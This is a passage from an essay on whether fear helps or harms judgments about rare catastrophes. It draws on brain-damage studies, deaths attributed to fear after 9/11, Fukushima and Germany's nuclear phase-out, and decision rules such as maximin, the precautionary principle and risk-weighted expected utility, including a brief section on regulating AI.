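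Cardinale and Marsh found this result in two small experiments, of 39 and 51 people, when they divided the participants into high and low scorers, but they found no steady relationship across the whole range of scores. Still, it is the most direct evidence here that someone who responds weakly to fear may overlook a moral feature of a risk. Cardinale and Marsh quote a sex offender who explained why he did not empathize with his frightened victims: "I've been frightened myself, and it wasn't unpleasant." People who live near a reactor may spend decades afraid of an accident that never happens. Their fear is a harm of technology A that is not included in the death toll, and a judge who has never found fear unpleasant could miss it. Other people could tell the judge to count it, but only because they know what fear is like.

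### Effort and harm

In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024) tested how 25 people with vmPFC damage treat others when the consequences are real. In each round, participants could rest for one credit or squeeze a handle hard for up to ten. The credits were worth money and went to either the participant or a stranger, depending on the round.

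The patients earned about as much for themselves as healthy people did, but about 27 percent less for the stranger. They chose to work for the stranger less often, and when they did, they sometimes failed to squeeze hard enough. They succeeded 95 percent of the time for themselves and 87 percent for the stranger, while healthy people succeeded about 97 percent of the time for both. If brain damage made the patients more devoted to the general good, they should have worked at least as hard for the stranger as healthy people did. The result also suggests that losing social emotions can weaken the motive to act, the last of the four measures of judgment. But the effect varied with the site of the damage, and patients with damage toward the side of the region were more helpful than the others.

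In *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy in dementia*, Phan, Lee and colleagues (2025) offered 23 people with a form of frontotemporal dementia that changes behavior more money for more electric shocks, either to themselves or to someone else. These patients were less reluctant to shock others or themselves than 20 people with Alzheimer's disease were, so they may have become less sensitive to bad outcomes in general, rather than only less compassionate. Nobody received any shocks, and the study had no healthy comparison group. Among all 43 patients, those less reluctant to harm others also tended to have less concern for other people's feelings and to break more rules in daily life.

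### Losing an emotion and never having it

Koenigs's patients suffered their brain damage as adults. They had learned that abandoning a baby is wrong when their emotions were still normal, and they kept that knowledge. *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that similar damage before the age of 16 can interfere with moral development and lead to severe antisocial behavior. It may therefore be easier to keep moral knowledge without emotion than to acquire it without emotion, in which case a judge who had never felt anything might lack that knowledge. But people injured young also keep misbehaving despite repeated correction, so they may have trouble learning from experience as well as feeling less.

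Each of these groups lacks more than dread. The people with vmPFC damage had also lost much of their compassion and guilt, and people with psychopathic traits may never have had much of either. Someone who felt compassion but no dread might refuse to push the man off the bridge, work hard for a stranger, and understand why other people hate being afraid.

The dilemmas are also poor tests of how people judge unlikely catastrophes. They usually treat outcomes as certain. For example, pushing the man will definitely save the other five. The quarantine scenario mentions a "considerable risk" but gives no probability. These studies therefore cannot show whether a person distinguishes a risk of 1 in 10,000 from a risk of 1 in a million, or cares more about a million deaths than a thousand.

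Choosing between technologies A and B is more like diverting the boxcar than pushing the man, because nobody has to touch a victim. Koenigs's patients judged indirect harms much as other people did, so they might also choose between A and B much as other people do. But a study of six patients could easily miss a modest difference, and Thomas, Croft and Tranel found one in judgments of indirect harm when the victim was a relative.

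## Deaths and costs from too much fear and from too little

Frightened people and governments make real choices, not just choices between imaginary technologies in experiments, and some of these have led to deaths. To blame a death on fear, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened if people had been calmer. This is feasible for road crashes and coal smoke, which kill people every year. It is much harder for an accident that might have happened at a reactor if a government had not closed it.

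### Driving instead of flying

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans stopped flying. Airline passengers traveled 20 percent fewer miles in October 2001 than a year earlier, and 12 percent fewer in December. Some people presumably drove instead, which is far more dangerous. *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006) reports that a 12-mile drive is about as likely to kill someone as a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles.

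*Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) describes how Gigerenzer estimated the extra road deaths after the September 11 attacks. He first estimated 353 for the last three months of 2001, and later extended the estimate to a full year. For each month, he took the average number of fatal crashes in the same month from 1996 to 2000, added nine because 2001 had been slightly worse than average even before the attacks, and counted any crashes beyond that as extra. He found 317 extra crashes from October to December and 1,188 in the next nine months. At 1.06 deaths per crash, he estimated that they killed about 1,595 people, six times the number of passengers who died on the hijacked planes.

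Another analysis used the trend in road deaths earlier in 2001 and arrived at 1,018 extra deaths in the first three months after the attacks. That is nearly three times Gigerenzer's first estimate, so the estimate depends heavily on how many deaths we would have expected without the attacks. Most of the increase in this analysis was on local roads, and pedestrians and cyclists made up an unusually large share of the dead, so people driving long distances instead of flying can't account for the whole increase.

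Gigerenzer's main evidence for a switch is that Americans drove more, especially on the rural interstate highways that carry much of the long-distance traffic. The table shows how much driving changed from a year earlier:

| Period | All roads | Rural interstates |
|---|---|---|
| January to August 2001 | +0.9% | +1.0% |
| October to December 2001 | +2.8% | +5.2% |
| January to March 2002 | +3.1% | +3.7% |
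| April to September 2002 | +2.9% | +2.2% |
| October 2002 to March 2003 | +0.5% | −0.2% |

The increase in driving began at the right time, but it is less clear that it ended when Gigerenzer says. The last row compares driving with months when it was already unusually high, so a small change means that people were still driving about as much. Yet fatal crashes had returned to normal. Driving also grew only about two percentage points faster than before the attacks, while fatal crashes rose by about 4 percent. Unless the extra miles were unusually dangerous, they account for only about half of the extra crashes.

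*Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* raises the more general objection that Gigerenzer risks the ecological fallacy of drawing conclusions about individuals from totals. National figures show less flying, more driving and more deaths, but not that the people who died had given up a flight.

Ayton and colleagues also describe a rival explanation, which Su, Tran and others proposed in 2009. Driving had grown by an average of 2.91 percent a year since 1970, so they did not consider a rise of 2.9 percent unusual. They found a significant increase in road deaths only in the Northeast, where drivers also received more citations for alcohol and drugs, and suggested that stress had made people drive worse. If they are right, the psychological effects of the attacks still led to road deaths, but not by leading people to choose the wrong way to travel.

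Gigerenzer and a colleague replied in 2012 by comparing all the states. In late 2001, people drove 27.2 more miles a month than a year earlier, while the average increase in the same months of the previous five years was 9.9 miles. Driving rose somewhat more in states near New York, where people had shown the most stress, but the increase depended more on how many highways and cars a state had. Road deaths rose where driving rose, and not particularly near the attacks. Another researcher found that fatal crashes rose more sharply among out-of-state drivers, which also suggests that some of the dead would otherwise have flown.

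Some people probably died because they were afraid to fly. But the estimate of 1,595 covers all the extra road deaths in the year after the attacks, and fear of flying may have caused only some of them.

Frightened people elsewhere had different alternatives. After bombs on trains in Madrid killed 191 people in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but they also drove less, and fewer of them died on the roads. In July 2005, bombs killed 52 people on London's underground and a bus. Ayton and colleagues calculated that people made 7 percent fewer underground journeys than expected over the following months, while counts of cyclists on main roads were about 11 percent higher than expected. In the second half of the year, 214 more cyclists than expected were injured or killed, with no detectable rise in car casualties.

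Nearly all of the 214 must have been injuries. London cyclists suffered about 16 deaths and 3,452 injuries in an average year, and at that ratio only one of the 214 would have died. The harm a fear causes therefore depends heavily on what people do instead of the thing they fear.

The people who drove instead of flying did nothing to prevent another hijacking by doing so, but closing a reactor makes it much less likely to melt down.

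### Japan after Fukushima

In March 2011, a tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and several melted down. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) give an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation that followed. Nobody had yet been able to attribute a death directly to radiation, although one projection is that it will eventually kill 130 people.

The projection presumably describes what will happen given that people left, so we can't conclude from it that the evacuation killed more than nine times as many people as it could have saved. To judge the evacuation, we would need to know how many people would have died if they had stayed. Officials had to decide before they knew how much radiation would escape. Someone who felt no dread might also have ordered people to leave, though perhaps fewer of them.

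Japan had been getting about 30 percent of its electricity from nuclear power. By May 2012 it had shut down every reactor, and power companies were burning more imported fossil fuel, which cost more. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, studied how this affected people in the 21 largest cities. Between January 2011 and December 2014, electricity prices rose by 38 percent in the Tokyo region but by 15 percent in Chugoku, which had used little nuclear power. These regional differences helped the researchers separate the effect of prices from other changes after the disaster.

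The researchers estimated that a 10 percent rise in the price of electricity led households to use about 3 percent less. Most Japanese homes outside the north rely on electricity for heating, and very cold weather killed more people when electricity was more expensive. From 2011 to 2014, the higher prices led to at least 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities. These cities have 28 percent of Japan's population, so the researchers put the national toll at over 4,500.

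Neidell and colleagues compare this toll with the 130 projected deaths from radiation. If we add deaths from the evacuation, the accident's toll rises to about 1,360, slightly more than the 1,280 deaths from higher prices that they estimated directly. Their conclusion that higher prices killed more people than the accident then depends on the national figure, which assumes that higher prices affected people in smaller towns in the same way.

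The total may be much higher if we include deaths from all the efforts to save electricity. The government asked regions to cut summer electricity use by as much as 15 percent. It told households to use fans instead of air conditioners where they could, and otherwise to set them to 28°C. In the Tokyo and Tohoku areas, the average air conditioner setting rose from 24.1°C to 26.4°C in the first summer. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) estimates that these campaigns led to nearly 7,710 premature deaths a year, especially on very hot days.

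Neidell and colleagues found no clear effect of prices on deaths in hot weather. The reason, He and Tanaka think, is that price increases explain only 10 to 30 percent of the fall in electricity use, and that people mostly responded to appeals and social pressure. That is plausible, but the two estimates of deaths are still far apart, at about 4,500 in four years and almost 8,000 in a single year.

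Not all of these deaths were due to fear. The government first shut down reactors in areas with a high risk of earthquakes, which a calm regulator might also have done. It closed those in safer places over the following months, as public worry grew, and these later closures are better evidence of the harm fear caused. Even with those closures, the government could have subsidized heating for poor households or told elderly people to ignore the campaign on very hot days. People died because of the closures combined with how the country made up for the lost electricity.

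### Germany's phase-out

Fukushima also changed policy in Germany, though the reactors there were no more dangerous than before. An earlier government had planned to close them all by 2022, and Angela Merkel's government had postponed the last closures to the 2030s. After about 250,000 people protested in March 2011, Merkel's government restored the 2022 deadline and immediately closed eight of the 17 reactors.

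*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, a 2019 draft by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, estimates that these and later closures cost about $12 billion a year. They trained a computer model on hourly data to predict how much each power plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. Coal replaced more than half of the lost nuclear power, and gas and imports replaced most of the rest. Jarvis and colleagues attributed more than 1,100 deaths a year to the added pollution. Valued at $7.9 million each, these deaths account for $8.7 billion of the total.

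When they estimated pollution from monitoring stations near the plants instead, the cost of the deaths was only $4.3 billion, equivalent to about 540 deaths a year. The published version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), gives a total cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it still from deaths. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Germany could have avoided 5,800 deaths since 2011, or roughly 500 a year. The figure of 1,100 is therefore probably too high, but hundreds of deaths a year is still a large toll.

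The closures also left Germany with less nuclear waste to store and fewer reactors that could melt down. According to the American Council on Science and Health, the draft valued these benefits at roughly $200 million a year, and at $2 billion on assumptions far more pessimistic than any in the literature.

We can check this with a rough calculation of our own. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that the Fukushima accident will cost $330 billion to $750 billion over 40 years. To be generous to the German government, we use the highest accident cost and the lowest published cost of the phase-out, €3 billion a year, and treat a euro as worth a dollar. On these assumptions, the closures were worth their cost if the closed reactors together had at least a 1 in 250 chance of such an accident each year.

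Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, count 363 reactors worldwide in 1985 and 441 today. If about 400 have been running for 40 years, there have been two accidents of the highest severity, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in 16,000 reactor-years. That is one accident per 8,000 reactor-years, or about a 1 in 800 chance each year for ten reactors. So the closures seem to have cost about three times their benefit, even on assumptions that favor them. Two accidents are too few for a reliable estimate, and German reactors may have been safer or more dangerous than average.

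The calculation also omits reasons for closing reactors that have nothing to do with the cost of accidents, such as the unfairness of leaving waste to later generations. But coal is also unfair to people who live downwind of a plant and did not agree to breathe its smoke. *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) cites a 2015 survey in which 81 percent of Germans supported the phase-out. Some of them may have cared about such unfairness, but Deschenes suggests that many people don't know the phase-out's costs. They can easily picture a nuclear accident, and some remember the fears after Chernobyl, whereas it is hard to trace anyone's death to a particular coal plant.

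### The slowdown after Chernobyl

One dramatic estimate of the cost of fear concerns the reactors that countries never built. In April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union and contaminated much of Europe. According to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016), about 20 new reactors a year came into service in the 15 years before the accident, but five years afterwards the average was four a year.

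Makarin and colleagues extended the earlier trend and estimated that the world would have had 389 more nuclear plants without Chernobyl, a figure quoted in Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*. They used satellite data to show that the air in nearby cities became cleaner after a nuclear plant opened, and from this they estimated that each additional plant would have saved more than 800,000 years of life. The total is 318 million years, though they warn that this figure "should not be interpreted literally".

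The biggest problem is the assumption that the trend would have continued. If it had, the world would now have almost twice as many reactors, and it is not clear who would have bought their electricity. In 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016. In 2016, 500 would have been enough to cover average consumption. Growth in demand slowed sharply in rich countries around the time of the accident, because electricity had stopped getting cheaper.

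Reactors were also expensive. Building one in North America or Europe costs $6 billion to $12 billion. Fear may account for some of this expense, since governments have imposed stricter safety standards. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) links pro-environmental politics in American states to higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. This suggests local opposition made reactors more expensive, though it doesn't show how much of that opposition came from dread.

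Makarin and colleagues emphasize lobbying. After Chernobyl, but not before, members of the US Congress who received more money from fossil fuel companies cast fewer votes for nuclear power than those who received less. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions made many more speeches against nuclear power after the accident. They did not talk more about hospitals, health or clean water, so general concern for public safety is an unlikely explanation.

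We can't divide the lost years of life neatly between fear and lobbying. The coal industry had lobbied against nuclear power for decades with little success, and probably did better after 1986 because voters were afraid. If a company paid a politician to exploit a fear that voters already had, removing either the money or the fear might have changed the vote.

Makarin and colleagues say that they cannot calculate how many meltdowns the slowdown prevented, but we can guess by using the same rough accident rate as before. If the 389 extra reactors had come into service steadily over 38 years, they would have run for about 7,400 reactor-years and had perhaps one more accident as severe as Chernobyl or Fukushima. According to Scientific American, Chernobyl's radiation will cause tens of thousands of cancers. Suppose another accident caused 50,000 cancers and each took 20 years of life, for a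 total of one million years. That is less than a third of 1 percent of Makarin's estimate. So even if fear caused only a small part of the slowdown, it probably took more years of life than it saved, unless an accident could be far worse than any so far.

Fear may even have increased the risk of an accident at the remaining reactors. Countries that stopped building new reactors kept old ones running past their planned retirement dates, and records show that older reactors have more small accidents.

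But the alarm over Chernobyl probably also saved lives. Engineers studied every reactor of the same design and corrected faults that had contributed to the explosion. The International Atomic Energy Agency strengthened its safety rules, and member countries promised to notify one another of accidents that could affect them. According to GZERO Media (2026), countries also adopted laws to protect workers and installed systems that shut reactors down faster. No reactor of Chernobyl's design has melted down since.

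An engineer without any dread could have recommended the same repairs after reading about the explosion. But the repairs also needed funding, and governments usually find money more quickly when voters are frightened. The earlier partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979 had caused much less alarm. Fear therefore plausibly helped people act on what the engineers knew. Unlike the closures, the repairs made reactors safer without replacing them with coal.

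### Warnings that people ignored

In many other cases, people were not afraid enough. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (two volumes, 2001 and 2013) mostly covers hazards that scientists or others had warned about before anyone took preventive action. The 14 cases in the first volume include asbestos, benzene, acid rain, mad cow disease and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, according to a list from Agriculture XPRT. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that governments sometimes ignored even warnings that were "loud and late".

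These cases show that ignoring warnings can be disastrous. The editors chose them because the hazards turned out to be real, so the cases don't show how often warnings are right.

The second volume tries to correct this with a chapter on false alarms, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013). They examined 88 cases that people had described as needless precaution and concluded that only four really were, even though critics of precaution had supplied many of the examples. The four were saccharin, food irradiation, a corn disease, and swine flu in the United States. In the other cases, the hazard was real, the science was still unsettled, or there was some other reason not to call it a regulatory false alarm.

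This doesn't mean that 84 of the precautions were wise. An unsettled case may still turn out to be a false alarm. More importantly, a precaution can do more harm than good even when the hazard is real. Reactors can melt down, so the German closures would not count as a false alarm by this test, but they would still have been a mistake if coal smoke killed more people than the reactors were likely to. The chapter is a good reply to people who think regulators usually invent dangers, but it can't show whether regulators respond sensibly to real ones.

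It is also doubtful that regulators needed more dread to act in the ignored cases. Asbestos and benzene kill people one at a time, often years after exposure, so they tend not to provoke the dread that a sudden catastrophe does. A regulator who calmly multiplied the number of exposed workers by their risk of cancer would have had good reason to act once there was enough evidence. Fear might have made the regulator act sooner, but so might a rule requiring action above a certain expected death toll.

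Coal smoke also belongs on this list. We can blame the deaths in Germany on too much fear of reactors or on too little fear of air pollution. If Germans had dreaded coal smoke as much as radiation, they might have closed the coal plants first, and their fear would then have saved lives. Someone who felt no dread would have no reason to prefer the less frightening danger and could just compare the numbers.

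### Catastrophes that did not happen

By these estimates, excessive fear of nuclear power has killed many more people than it has saved. But the deaths it caused are easier to estimate than the deaths it prevented. Cold and pollution kill people every year, so researchers can compare deaths across places and times. If closing a German reactor prevented a meltdown in 2019, there would be no meltdown deaths to count, and researchers can't observe what would have happened had the reactor stayed open.

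Suppose a country rejects technology A, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people, and instead uses technology B, which kills 15,000 people over a century. A would probably have killed nobody in that time, but its expected death toll was 10,000. A historian who counted only B's victims would conclude that the choice caused 15,000 deaths, when it raised the expected death toll by 5,000.

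Now suppose that A was twice as dangerous, with a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000. Its expected toll over the century would be 20,000 deaths, so choosing B would have saved 5,000 lives on average. Yet if the country had built A, it would still have had a 98 percent chance of killing nobody in that time. The historian would find the same 15,000 victims of B and no accidents at A whether the country's fear had been wise or foolish.

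Counting deaths therefore makes precautions against rare catastrophes look worse than they are. The bias is stronger for rarer and larger catastrophes, because more of the benefit then comes from preventing something that probably would not have happened anyway. If a danger killed everyone, nobody would be left to count the deaths caused by too little fear.

This doesn't justify assuming that every expensive or harmful precaution averted something terrible. Anyone could defend any precaution that way, including the people who drove instead of flying. We can estimate the chance of an accident from smaller failures and from how a machine works, then multiply it by the likely harm, as the rough calculation for Germany did. The closures still looked like a bad decision after counting the accidents they might have prevented. We have thousands of years of combined operating experience with reactors,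 but we may have none with a new technology, and a calm judge would then have to guess at the probability just as a frightened one would.

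## Worst-case precaution compared with expected-value reasoning

A judge who cannot feel fear can still be careful by following a rule such as maximin, but some rules for being careful are worse guides than fear.

### Choosing by the worst outcome

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires only a ranking of the outcomes, so we can use it even when nobody knows the probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* has an example of how it can go wrong. One option is worth either 7 or 6 points, and another is worth either 15 or 5. Maximin favors the first, because 6 is better than 5. But if each option has a 99 percent chance of its better outcome, the expected values are 6.99 and 14.9. Choosing the first option means giving up more than half the expected value to improve the worst outcome by one point.

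Maximin is also a poor guide to safety measures. If a second wall around technology A would cut the yearly chance of an accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, a person following maximin would have no reason to pay for it, because the worst outcome would be the same. But someone who dreads the accident would probably want the wall.

### Weak and strong precautionary principles

Governments usually express caution more loosely, as a precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference, contains a weak version. It rules out using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage, but it doesn't require any particular action.

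Sunstein (2003) says in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that no reasonable person could object to weak versions of the principle. He still thinks they serve a purpose, because in one poll nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until we are sure it is a problem.

Sunstein defines the strong version of the precautionary principle as requiring governments to regulate anything that might endanger people or damage the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the rules are expensive. Some strong versions also require the people who want to use a technology to prove that it is safe. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement of this kind in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until there is strong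 public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely.

Sunstein objects that the strong principle "leads in no direction at all" because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Slow approval of new drugs protects patients from harmful ones but also deprives them of good ones. A ban on asbestos leads manufacturers to use substitutes, some of which also cause cancer. The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency said in 2001 that the cost of removing arsenic had forced some water companies to close, and that their customers then dug wells with even worse water. Countries that shut down nuclear reactors burned more coal.

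In our example, the strong principle forbids A because it might kill a million people, and B because it will kill 150 a year. It also forbids going without both if people would then die for lack of electricity.

Yet many people think the principle tells them what to do. Sunstein's explanation is that they see only some of the risks, because they notice losses more than missed benefits, assume that nature is benign, remember vivid disasters and neglect probability. If he is right, someone who dreads A's accident will apply the principle to A, forget B's victims, and get a clear answer. A judge who felt no dread and applied the principle strictly would reject every option. So the strong principle cannot replace dread, because people rely on dread, or something like it, to choose which risk to apply the principle to.

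### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to rescue maximin by restricting it. Drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, he proposed using it only when four conditions hold, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists:

1. Nobody has reliable knowledge of the probabilities.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
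3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner thinks these conditions plausibly hold for climate change. They don't hold for A and B, because we know the probabilities. Even if we didn't, choosing A would save 150 lives in every year without an accident, and no one should treat that gain as unimportant.

Critics reply that the conditions make the decision too easy. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, points out that when all of them hold, many other decision rules lead to the same choice as maximin, so we can't use these cases to determine which rule to follow when precaution is expensive. *There is no core to precaution* argues that no single rule can capture precaution, and instead describes a variety of practices from navigation.

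Some real decisions come close to meeting Gardiner's conditions. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which would be made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Such bacteria might escape the immune defenses of people, animals and plants. Nobody can say how likely a catastrophe is, and researchers can pursue many of the benefits by making mirror molecules without living cells. The choice may be easy once someone has described it, but scientists had treated mirror life as an attractive goal for years.

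### Steel's test of consistency

Steel thinks the answer to Sunstein is proportionality, which he divides into two requirements. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also forbid it. Efficiency means preferring less costly precautions among those that pass this test.

Suppose a government bans anything that might kill even one person. It cannot consistently replace A with B, because B's pollution also kills people. If it bans only what might kill 100,000 people at once, it can make the switch, because B's pollution never kills that many at once. But it might still keep A if engineers could make a large accident impossible for less than the cost of switching.

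This is a good answer to the charge that precaution always forbids everything. It does not settle which precaution to take, because a government could instead ban whatever is certain to kill more than 100 people a year, and then consistently replace B with A. Steel wants people to adjust the conditions to each case and to match the aggressiveness of a precaution to how plausible and severe the threat is. That is sensible, but whoever sets the conditions largely decides the result. A person who dreads nuclear accidents and a person who has watched a parent die of lung disease might set them differently, and both could be consistent.

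### Precaution about AI

The legal scholar Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that governments should follow maximin when they regulate AI. He is responding to writers who think AI's catastrophic risks are too uncertain to justify regulation. Part of his reply is that we can roughly estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities that someone builds AI far more capable than people, that its goals conflict with ours, and that it then destroys or displaces us. Precedents such as the extinctions caused by invasive species provide some evidence for each estimate.

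But anyone who has such an estimate can use expected value and does not need maximin. Tokson cites a survey in which many AI experts put the chance of extinction, or something equally bad, at 10 percent or more. With 8 billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction from 10 percent to 9.9 percent saves 8 million lives on average, even before we count future generations. A strict follower of maximin would see no benefit in this, because the worst outcome would still be extinction. So maximin does not support modest measures such as the California bill Tokson favored, which would have set basic safety requirements but which the governor vetoed soon afterwards.

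Maximin supports a complete ban if the ban would make extinction by AI impossible, but people would then lose the benefits of AI. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule a "terrible idea" for regulation in general, though he finds it attractive in some circumstances, for instance when nobody can assign probabilities. Even then, he thinks regulators should be careful about applying it if a ban would be very costly or if the technology might lead to "miracles". An AI with a small chance of ending humanity and a small chance of curing most diseases would fail Gardiner's second condition, that people care little about the possible gains, because most people do care about curing diseases.

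It is also hard to get anyone to stick to a rule. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, a University of Texas essay on whether the precautionary principle is helpful, mentions that American AI companies gave the Biden administration voluntary assurances of precaution in 2023. These assurances had largely disappeared by early 2025, especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model that seemed to threaten the American companies' lead. A rule can specify what caution requires of a company, but it does not supply a motive to comply, which dread may provide.

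### How expected value can favor caution

Whether expected value plays down catastrophes depends on how quickly the probability falls as the harm grows. It can seem to, because multiplying by a tiny probability makes even a huge harm look small. Suppose that technologies C and D each have a 1 in 100 chance every year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. An accident ten times as large is a hundred times less likely with C, but only five times less likely with D.

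| Deaths in the accident | Yearly chance with C | Expected deaths | Yearly chance with D | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 500 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | 1 in 2,500 | 40 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1 in 12,500 | 80 |

The total is about 11 deaths a year for C and 150 for D. If D's pattern continues up to accidents that kill a billion people, its total rises to 1,270, and half of that comes from a 1 in 1.6 million chance. Someone who judged the two technologies by their first 50 years would probably see no difference between them.

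Statisticians say that D has a fatter tail than C. The abstract of Sunstein's article describes fat tails as cases in which very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones, but the argument holds under a much weaker condition. With D, larger accidents are always less likely than smaller ones, yet they still account for most of the total.

The economist Martin Weitzman applied this idea to global warming in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He argued that because scientists have little data on extreme warming, their estimates of its probability should have a fat tail, meaning that the probability falls slowly as the warming gets more extreme. He also made the common assumption that a given loss hurts people more the poorer they are, without limit as their consumption approaches zero. Together, these assumptions make the expected loss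 infinite, which implies that society should give up almost everything to reduce the risk.

Weitzman did not recommend doing that. He thought the infinite result was a warning about cost-benefit analysis. To get a finite answer, an economist has to cut off the tail somewhere or limit how bad the end of civilization would be, and that decision may affect the answer more than anything known about the most likely amount of warming.

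William Nordhaus, whose economic models of climate change Weitzman was criticizing, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the infinite loss appears only under special assumptions. It disappears if the worst outcome is only finitely bad, or if the probability of extreme outcomes falls somewhat faster as they get worse. The same reasoning would also require unlimited spending on any tiny risk of ruin, such as an asteroid strike, which is close to fanaticism. And people can learn as the planet warms and cut emissions further if the danger proves greater than expected.

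Nordhaus is right that nobody should base policy on an infinite loss. But D's expected toll is finite, and most of it comes from accidents nobody has seen. His point about learning applies more to slow dangers than to sudden ones, because people who wait for D's largest accident before acting cannot correct their mistake afterwards. Someone who felt no dread but took fat tails seriously could therefore be more cautious about a new technology than a frightened person who relied on experience.

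### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

A person can also be cautious when the probabilities are known. The philosopher Lara Buchak (2017) argues in *Precis of Risk and Rationality* that a rational choice depends on how much we value the outcomes, how likely they are, and how much weight we give to worse outcomes compared with better ones. This weighting is our attitude to risk, and she thinks reasonable people can differ about it.

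Her rule, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the worst outcome and adds the improvements we might get. For an option with two outcomes, the value is:

worst + r(p) × (best − worst)

Here *p* is the probability of the better outcome, and *r* is a function that expresses our attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², possible improvements count for less, and the worst outcome counts for more.

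With r(p) = p², and each death counted as a loss of 1, technology A has a value of −1,000,000 + (0.9999² × 1,000,000), or about −200. B has only one outcome, so its value is −150. A now counts as about 200 deaths a year instead of 100, and B becomes the better choice.

Squaring is equivalent to imagining two separate years of running A and counting only the worse one. The chance that at least one of those years contains an accident is about 2 in 10,000, which is why the figure doubles.

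Many people choose this way with money. Sunstein notes that most would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1 percent chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble loses only $19.80 on average. With r(p) = p², the gamble counts as a loss of about $39, so it makes sense to prefer the certain loss of $20.

A person using this rule still responds to probability. The table shows how many deaths A counts as under different rules, before and after the engineers build their wall. B always counts as 150 deaths.

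| Rule | A at 1 in 10,000 | A at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 100 | 1 |
| r(p) = p² | 200 | 2 |
| r(p) = p^2.5 | 250 | 2.5 |
| Weights from the students who chose between side effects | about 200,000 | about 50,000 |
| Maximin | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The fourth row uses the curve that Suter and colleagues fitted to students' choices between medications. It extends that curve well beyond their data, so it doesn't measure how people weigh a million deaths. But it helps show that choosing B doesn't reveal which rule a person follows. Four of the five rules favor B at first, yet only Buchak's rule would lead someone to switch to A once the wall is up.

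The formula doesn't refer to feelings, and anyone could calculate it. It also keeps caution separate from belief, because a person who uses r(p) = p² can still believe that the chance is 1 in 10,000. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the idea of giving more weight to evidence of danger than to evidence of safety comes from Jonas's priority of the bad prognosis. Critics respond that weighting evidence this way will distort our picture of the world in the long run.

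Philosophers disagree about whether we need a new rule for this. Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. For example, someone who uses ordinary expected value but thinks a million simultaneous deaths are as bad as two million separate ones will also count A as 200 deaths. It doesn't matter here who is right, because a judge without dread could use either method.

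### Choosing the weight for other people

If we write the rule as r(p) = p^k, A counts as about 100 × k deaths. An official who sets k at 1.4 will choose A, and one who sets it at 1.6 will choose B. The mathematics does not determine which value they should use. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) extends the rule further, which gives officials even more options to choose from.

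Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, sees little hope that people will converge on one attitude to risk, but she thinks there are limits. She suggests, tentatively, that caring about five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half is close to the most cautious attitude a reasonable person could have. That corresponds roughly to k = 2.5. Maximin is unreasonable, in her view, because it gives no credit at all for the chance of something better. If k cannot exceed 2.5, then B would be the wrong choice if it killed 300 people a year, however much anyone recoiled from A. (A different formula could weigh the two halves in the same way and give more weight to very rare disasters.)

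Buchak thinks that when we choose for other people without knowing their attitudes to risk, we should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. Her example is a driver who discovers that the back seat belts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to take them anyway, but not to have the belts repaired and arrive late.

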